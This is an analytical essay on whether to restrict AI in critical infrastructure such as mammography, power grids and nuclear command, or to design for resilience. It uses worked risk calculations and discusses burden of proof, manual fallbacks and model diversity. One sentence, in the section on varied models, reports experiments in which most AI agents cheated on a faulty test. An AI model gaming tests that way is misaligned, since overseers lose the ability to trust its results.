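Human error in medicine is common enough that restricting a good AI system could lead to many deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year.

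The best evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 needed a second radiologist. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do in the AI group.

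Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have done harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Gains also depend on how clinics use the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose 13.8 percent in a Korean study where AI assisted a single reader, but barely changed in another trial where AI replaced one of two radiologists.

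In MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram, so limiting autonomy need not give up this benefit. But Sánchez reports a trial of harder diagnostic problems in which doctors working on written cases scored 76 percent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. If the same held for real patients, requiring doctors to make the final decision would lose most of the model's potential benefit. This is only one trial, though, and real patients do not arrive with their symptoms neatly written up. Some deployed systems also perform badly. One that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored 0.63 in an outside test on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

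Benefits can be weighed against lost skill in the same way. In a trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The Polish study found that this share fell by 6 percentage points when doctors worked without AI after getting used to it. If both figures applied at one clinic, using AI would still raise the overall share unless the AI was unavailable for more than about 70 percent of procedures.

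AI agents that run power grids have no comparable record, since most are still research projects. A regulator deciding whether to allow one would know roughly how often human operators fail but very little about the AI's rarest failures.

### How small the chance of disaster must be

Suppose that human operation of a grid causes 10 units of harm a year. AI operation causes 4 units a year in ordinary accidents, but each year there is also a chance *p* of a failure that causes 1,000 units. The average harm from AI operation is then 4 + 1,000*p* units a year, which equals 10 when *p* is 0.6 percent, or one such failure every 167 years on average. AI operation is safer only if such failures are rarer than that.

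The AI's advantage in ordinary accidents would show up quickly, as it did for Waymo, but estimating *p* would take far longer. If *p* were exactly 0.6 percent, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year) would be 0.994ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 500 system-years. A regulator would therefore need about 500 system-years without a disaster to rule out a higher *p* with 95 percent confidence.

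A hundred grids could supply that in five years, but only if their failures were independent. If all hundred used the same model, and the most likely disaster was one that struck them all at once, the regulator would have seen only five chances for it to happen instead of 500. Five years without such a disaster would still be consistent with a yearly probability as high as 45 percent.

Updates weaken the record further. If the developer replaced the model every three months, each version would accumulate only 25 system-years across the hundred grids. That record alone would rule out only a yearly chance above about 11 percent. The older versions' record is still some evidence if the new version behaves much as they did, but even an improvement can change a system's behavior. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version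 used in the MASAI trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. This apparent improvement also changes which mammograms get a second reader, so a clinic using the new version is no longer doing quite what the trial tested.

A shared failure would probably also do more harm, because neighboring grids could not help one another. If that raised the harm per grid to 3,000 units, the break-even chance would fall to 0.2 percent and the record needed would grow to about 1,500 system-years.

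The figure for human operation is open to the same doubt, because ten quiet years would not include a blackout like the one in 2003. If human operation also carried a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a 1,000-unit disaster, its true expected loss would be 13 units a year, and AI would be the better choice if *p* were below 0.9 percent.

### How restriction can add risk

The calculation so far assumes that people obey the restriction, but they may not. In a 2024 survey of office workers by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI, and offices differ from control rooms, but an operator with a phone could do the same thing. An unapproved tool may be worse than an approved one because nobody has tested it for the job, it keeps no record for investigators, and it may send confidential data outside the company.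 A ban that cut AI use by 80 percent but made each remaining use five times as risky would not reduce the total risk.

Employees can evade a ban on asking AI for advice more easily than a ban on letting it control equipment. An employee can photograph a screen and ask a chatbot about it, but cannot easily connect the chatbot to a switch on an isolated network. A company that wants to keep AI away from its equipment can therefore reduce the temptation to use unapproved chatbots by offering a tested tool for questions and paperwork.

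Restriction can also slow defenders without slowing attackers. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to spread to other computers, and the fastest took 51 seconds. If a utility's AI needed a person's approval to disconnect an infected computer, and approval took 20 minutes, the AI would stop the average intruder but not the fastest one. Repairing software flaws has also become faster. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. Attackers can use similar systems to find flaws and have no reason to wait for approval.

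Acting fast is also dangerous for defenders, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. Separate permissions for different actions would help here too. The AI could disconnect an office laptop on its own but would need approval to disconnect the controls of a water treatment plant.

Finally, an organization that avoids AI gets no practice with it. If a staff shortage or a new policy then forces it to adopt AI in a hurry, its operators will not know what the system's mistakes look like. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares AI to the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have been exposed to cyberattacks ever since. The comparison supports caution as much as early adoption, because those utilities had plenty of experience with the internet and still remained exposed. The paper calls for putting safeguards in place before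 AI becomes too costly to remove.

A company can get some practice with an AI system by running it alongside its operators, without letting it control anything, and comparing its recommendations with what the operators did. This reveals bad advice, but not how the grid would have responded to it or how operators would behave once they trusted the system. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in stages on public roads, yet still had to withdraw them from freeways. Some lessons come only from real use, so a restriction that allows no limited trials also prevents companies from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it.

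### Pressure from rivals

A company that restricts its own AI pays the full cost but may get only part of the benefit. Suppose a power company could save $10 million a year by dismissing the trained staff who back up its AI. Without them, blackouts would cost an extra $25 million a year on average, of which the company would pay $5 million and its customers $20 million. The company would gain $5 million a year by dismissing them, but society as a whole would lose $15 million.

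In this example the company has a reason to cut back on safety even without a competitor, and rivals give it another. Maas, drawing on research into technology races, warns that such races can push developers to cut corners even when their leaders are nominally committed to safety. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that cannot see how careful its rivals are may assume they are careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI developers disclose too little about their tests and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims.

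Governments face similar pressure. Pendleton and colleagues describe reflexive opposition to regulation in the United States and a widespread desire to secure the country's technological lead. They also note that prominent AI companies have recently called for slowing their own development and suggested more oversight. These calls are consistent with competitive pressure if a company would accept a limit that also bound its rivals but fears adopting one alone.

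Some limits need no such coordination, because they mainly protect whoever adopts them. California's order covered only its own freeways, but Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets as well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had also suspended service during the San Francisco power cut and told its cars to park. Waymo had a lot to lose. After a car from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business the following year.

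Armies also adopt limits on their own. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The locks protected Americans from theft and unauthorized use of their own weapons. But a rule that drones must pause before firing could help an enemy that has no such rule, so one army can hardly guard against a flash war alone.

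| Limit | Who gains if one actor adopts it alone | What it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cutoff on a trading firm's losses | Mainly the firm | Good management, with inspections |
| Trained backup staff for a grid that AI runs | Mainly the public | A law |
| Codes that unlock nuclear weapons | The country that owns them, and everyone else | The country's own decision |
| A pause before drones fire in battle | Possibly the enemy | An agreement between rivals |

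Self-interest is not always enough even for a cutoff on a firm's own losses, as Knight Capital's unconnected limit showed.

A national law works best where foreign companies cannot undercut domestic ones. A utility in Ohio does not lose customers to one in China, so a state could require backup staff without putting the utility at much of a disadvantage. Trading firms and AI developers can move their business abroad more easily, and no single government can restrict every country's army. The claim that competition makes restriction impossible is therefore much weaker for power and water than for finance or war.

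### Who should have to prove what

Nobody can reliably measure the risk of rare disasters in advance, so the case for restricting AI depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Maas suggests that limits on AI could be based on the precautionary principle. Under its best-known form, from a 1992 United Nations declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require anyone who introduces a technology to show first that it is safe.

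The case for precaution is that a country that adopts a useful technology five years late loses five years of benefits, but it may never recover from a large enough disaster. The developer also knows the most about its system and expects to profit from it, so it is reasonable to make the developer pay for evidence that it is safe. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, calls rare and severe AI failures "algorithmic black swans" and argues that proposed laws focus too much on immediate harms to prepare for the rare, severe ones. In a news report on LexisNexis, Koopman similarly says that after robotaxis responded poorly to the San Francisco power cut, regulators should demand some proof that they could handle an earthquake.

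Opponents of restriction reply that delay also kills people, although the victims can't be identified. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent a serious crash about every eight days. By that estimate, pausing them for a year would mean about 45 more serious crashes. If a country that screens a million women a year waited five years to adopt AI-supported reading, its radiologists would miss about 7,000 cancers that AI support would have helped them find, at the rates in the MASAI trial, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm. A strict burden of proof can also be impossible to meet, because a company can't collect 500 system-years of experience with a system it is forbidden to run. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally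 that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

The grid example shows how much the standard of proof matters. Suppose the regulator thinks *p* is either 0.1 percent or 2 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, AI operation causes 5 units of harm a year, and each year of delay causes 5 units of avoidable harm. If it is 2 percent, AI operation causes 24 units a year, 14 more than human operators would. To minimize expected harm, the regulator should allow the AI if it is at least 74 percent sure that the lower figure is right. Requiring 95 percent confidence would therefore sometimes lead to avoidable deaths. But because the threshold is well above even odds, a developer could not win approval merely by pointing out that nobody had proved its system dangerous.

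Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad the worst case is. If a disaster cost 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, as a nuclear war might, the break-even chance of one would fall to 0.0006 percent a year, and a regulator would need about 500,000 disaster-free system-years to rule out anything higher. No operating record could meet that standard, and engineering analysis would struggle to. The burden for nuclear launch decisions should therefore fall on anyone who wants to use AI, and they probably cannot meet it. For driverless taxis, it should fall on those who want to keep them off the road, because the worst known shared failures have been traffic jams and the benefits are already measurable. Power and water systems fall between the two, and a regulator could allow a trial in one district that its neighbors could supply if the AI failed.

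## Designing for recovery instead of restriction

The main alternative to keeping AI out of critical functions is to allow it but design those functions so that failures stay small and staff can restore service quickly. Supporters call this resilience. A city with a resilient power supply may still have blackouts, but they would affect a few districts for hours instead of the whole city for days.

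### Anticipation and resilience

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a choice between anticipation, which is predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which is coping with them after they appear. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind." Forbidding the sale of a drug is an example of anticipation. An innovative drug industry provides resilience because it can develop treatments for diseases nobody predicted.

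Suppose a city has ten blackouts a year, each lasting ten hours, and engineers can foresee and prevent four of them. The city would still be without power for 60 hours a year. If it instead hired enough repair crews to halve the length of every blackout, it would be without power for 50 hours, and engineers would not need to foresee any of the blackouts.

Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He favored anticipation when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) also wrote that a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from if it were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In Perrow's terms, such a society would be extremely tightly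 coupled.

These conditions conflict when a danger is both unpredictable and irreversible, as an AI failure in nuclear command could be. Uncertainty favors resilience, but nobody can recover from a nuclear war. Excluding AI from launch decisions partly avoids the conflict, because a government can do that without predicting how the AI would fail.

### The case for resilience to AI failures

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They draw on Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways to govern new technologies: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which mostly deal with harm afterward. All four writers think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because AI's risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability has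 problems too, such as uncertainty about what caused a harm. Resilience still requires preparation, just as a utility must train repair crews before a blackout.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many measures that they expect to help however AI develops, including early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They are more cautious about promoting competition and releasing models openly. Both would make society less dependent on a few companies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

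Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. If only a few companies could build it, many services would rely on the same models, and one flaw could affect them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. This is a good argument about common-mode failure, but it doesn't count against a rule that keeps AI away from a utility's switches. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments "can and must" regulate new, highly consequential uses of AI, and cite the circuit breakers adopted after the 2010 flash crash as a good example. But they object to labeling a whole field high-risk, because tasks within a field can differ more than fields do. That favors separate permissions for a grid agent's actions over a ban on AI throughout the control room.

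Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticize people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This criticism applies less to power grids, where AI has no comparable safety record.

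Resilience also depends on companies taking basic precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident companies would do so. That is a reason to require backups and drills by law, at least where failures would harm the public most.

### Acting before dependence sets in

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on research into systems whose many parts interact unpredictably. For example, a power outage can cut internet service, which can cause more power outages. AI could create a similar loop if it controlled the water supply that cools the data centers it runs in. Kolt and his colleagues criticize the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. That definition fits normal accidents badly, because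 nobody foresees the interactions that cause them.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale, to keep revising rules as they learn more, and to use risk thresholds suited to cascading failures. The researchers argue that waiting can make intervention useless, as when a country closes its borders after a disease has already spread inside it. The drawback of intervening early is that regulators know the least at the start.

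Early rules are also more likely to be mistaken, so they should be easy to reverse. A regulator could require utilities to keep their manual controls for five years and then review the requirement. Maintaining controls that proved unnecessary would waste some money, but a utility that scrapped its controls and then needed them might take years to buy new ones and train people to use them.

Pendleton and colleagues, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also want resilience measures in US infrastructure to start now. They expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. AI also needs power, water and telecommunications, so a blackout could disable an AI system that a utility needed to end the blackout, unless that system had its own power supply. Pendleton and colleagues think today's heavy investment in AI can fund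 resilience measures, but only for a limited time. Adding a backup is usually cheaper while a company is still designing a system than after it has built everything else around the AI.

How urgent it is to design for recovery depends on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that adoption would stay slow in high-consequence tasks, partly because of regulation. Pendleton and colleagues say that infrastructure companies increasingly rely on AI for core operations. Both could be right if AI has spread widely but companies can still run without it. A utility could find out whether it can run without AI by switching it off for a shift.

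### Physical separation

Air traffic control shows how separation loosens coupling. Controllers generally keep airliners at cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If one plane is five miles behind another and gaining at 60 nautical miles an hour, the controller has five minutes to correct the problem. At one mile, the controller would have only one minute. The rule gives pilots and controllers time to fix a mistake before it affects a second plane, though it doesn't make mistakes less likely. Air lanes also reduce complexity, because planes cross paths in fewer places.

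Separating power grids can contain failures, but it can also limit emergency imports of electricity. Texas has its own grid, so the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States could not spread there. But when a storm froze Texas power plants in February 2021, the state could import little electricity, and millions of homes lost power. More than 200 people died in the storm. As a compromise, Quebec exchanges power with its neighbors mainly through direct-current links, which carry electricity without synchronizing the grids. Quebec largely escaped the 2003 blackout and can still import power.

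AI agents could have similarly limited connections. An agent in one district might be able to request a fixed amount of power from the next district but not operate that district's switches. Operators would then have far fewer possible interactions to understand.

### Manual fallback

A manual fallback loosens coupling by giving operators a substitute for the AI. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand, though the companies' automatic controls took much longer to repair. Staff might have to restore power the same way if an AI agent opened the wrong switches.

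In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Losing only the AI would usually be less serious than losing all automation, because older software could keep running. But if a company replaces that software with AI, manual operation may be its only fallback.

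The time limit matters because harm can rise sharply once customers' own backups run out. If a hospital has generator fuel for 72 hours, a two-day blackout is expensive but manageable, while a four-day blackout could kill patients. Utilities therefore need to know how long their most vulnerable customers can go without service, and to practice restoring it within that time.

Fallbacks also need people who know how to use them, and CyberScoop reports that many power and water companies are already losing skilled workers to retirement. It says CISA and its partners advise that staff learn to check AI results against other sensors and direct observation. If an AI system reports that a compressor is overheating, for example, someone should read the temperature on the machine itself, an independent reading of the kind that operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

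How the AI stops also matters. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same guidance says AI should be able to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations." An agent that shut down halfway through rerouting power could leave the grid worse off than if it had never started. Its designers could have separate software finish or undo the rerouting before staff take over.

*Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports similar advice to executives from a trade group for infrastructure operators. Deciding which assets matter most is a sensible first step, because few companies can practice running everything manually.

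### Varied models and suppliers

Using different AI models protects against common-mode failure, but it does not reduce the average number of failures. Suppose ten utilities use AI, and each model has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year. If all ten use the same model, they have a 1 percent chance of all failing together. If they use ten models that fail independently, the chance that at least one utility fails rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance that two or more fail in the same year is only about 0.4 percent. Both arrangements average one utility failure every ten years, but using different models is better because when one utility fails, the other nine can help it.

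However, models from different companies may not fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate programs to the same specification, then ran each program a million times. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI models trained on similar data may also share mistakes. But in Vaid's experiments, agents based on one model always reported the faulty test, while most of the others cheated.

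Variety also has practical drawbacks and limits. Crews lent by a neighboring utility may not know the local system, and agents built on different models may interact in ways that no single developer tested. Different models may also run in the same data center, where one power failure would stop them all. A regulator that wants variety has to check for shared cloud providers and other shared services, as well as which models are used.

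### Shared incident reports

Operators cannot foresee every combination of failures, but they can learn about individual failures from others. For example, the Davis-Besse warning might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island recognize the stuck valve. Incident reports therefore make a system less complex for its operators, even if the equipment stays the same.

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) wants the law to require a system, focused on national security, for handling incidents once AI is in use. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress could require AI companies to report incidents. Thallam blames recent failures during AI tests on faulty test environments that existing security standards could have prevented. If so, many reported incidents would involve familiar mistakes, which are usually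 the easiest to fix.

Aviation offers a model for getting people to report problems. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies may still worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so public versions might have to leave out some details. People also can't report failures they don't notice, which is a serious limitation when an AI system is opaque.

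### When recovery is not enough

Recovery is possible only if people survive the failure and still have what they need to restore service. Designers therefore cannot rely on it for nuclear launches, and it can also be difficult on power grids. Staff can close a switch in minutes, but a utility may wait two years or more for a new large transformer. If an AI agent burned out several at once, trained crews could not restore full service until replacements arrived. Utilities can keep spares, but many large transformers are built to order and do not fit elsewhere.

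Spare capacity is expensive, and companies tend to find uses for it. High-altitude aircraft once had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. As altimeters improved, regulators reduced the distance to 1,000 feet so that more planes could use efficient altitudes. Better instruments may have kept the risk low in that case. Cutting power reserves because AI forecasts are more accurate can be riskier, as in the earlier forecasting example.

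Competition adds to the pressure to cut spare capacity. Grid operators partly address this by paying some power stations to stand by and spreading the cost over all customers, so no company gains by going without spare capacity. Governments could pay for trained crews and spare transformers in the same way, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience needs funding every year, whereas a government can pass a ban without spending much itself.

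Adding safeguards can also add complexity, as Sagan found in nuclear forces. Wildavsky devoted a chapter of his book to whether adding safety devices to nuclear plants makes them safer. A backup contributed to a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 that killed 71 people. Two planes were on course to collide, and a controller told one to descend. Seconds later, that plane's automatic collision warning system told its crew to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended, while the other plane's crew descended because their own warning system told them to.

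Separation had already failed by then, and the warning system would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. But the crews had no single clear rule on which instruction to obey. A utility that adds a second AI system to check the first also needs such a rule. The rule could be to stop all switching when the two systems disagree, but only if stopping is safe. Simple safeguards, such as a switch that disconnects the AI, are easier to test and less likely to interfere with one another.

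### Where resilience and restriction coincide

A serious commitment to resilience also restricts AI. A utility that must be able to run without AI cannot use the deepest form of integration, which is giving AI control without a fallback. The requirement can also limit how much the utility gains from AI. Suppose AI lets a grid safely carry 950 megawatts over lines that staff can manage only up to 800. If the AI stops at peak demand, staff have to cut off 150 megawatts, or about 16 percent of the load. The utility could pay factories or data centers to accept sudden cuts. If it found only 100 megawatts of such customers, it should not carry more than 900 megawatts with AI.

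The two policies differ most in the evidence they require. A regulator who insists on proof that AI is safe might need 500 system-years without a disaster, as in the earlier grid example. A regulator who relies on recovery needs evidence that staff can take over and restore service in time, and a few days of drills can provide some of that evidence. Recovery is therefore much more practical to rely on wherever failures are survivable. But drills show only that staff can handle failures about as large as the ones they practiced. If they practice losing one district, the regulator still doesn't know whether they could restore a whole region.

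Recovery also can't begin until the damage stops. An AI agent that can open 100 switches a minute may black out a city before anyone reaches the fallback controls, so the company may need to limit the agent's speed as well. The company would still need to require strict approval for actions that could burn out transformers.
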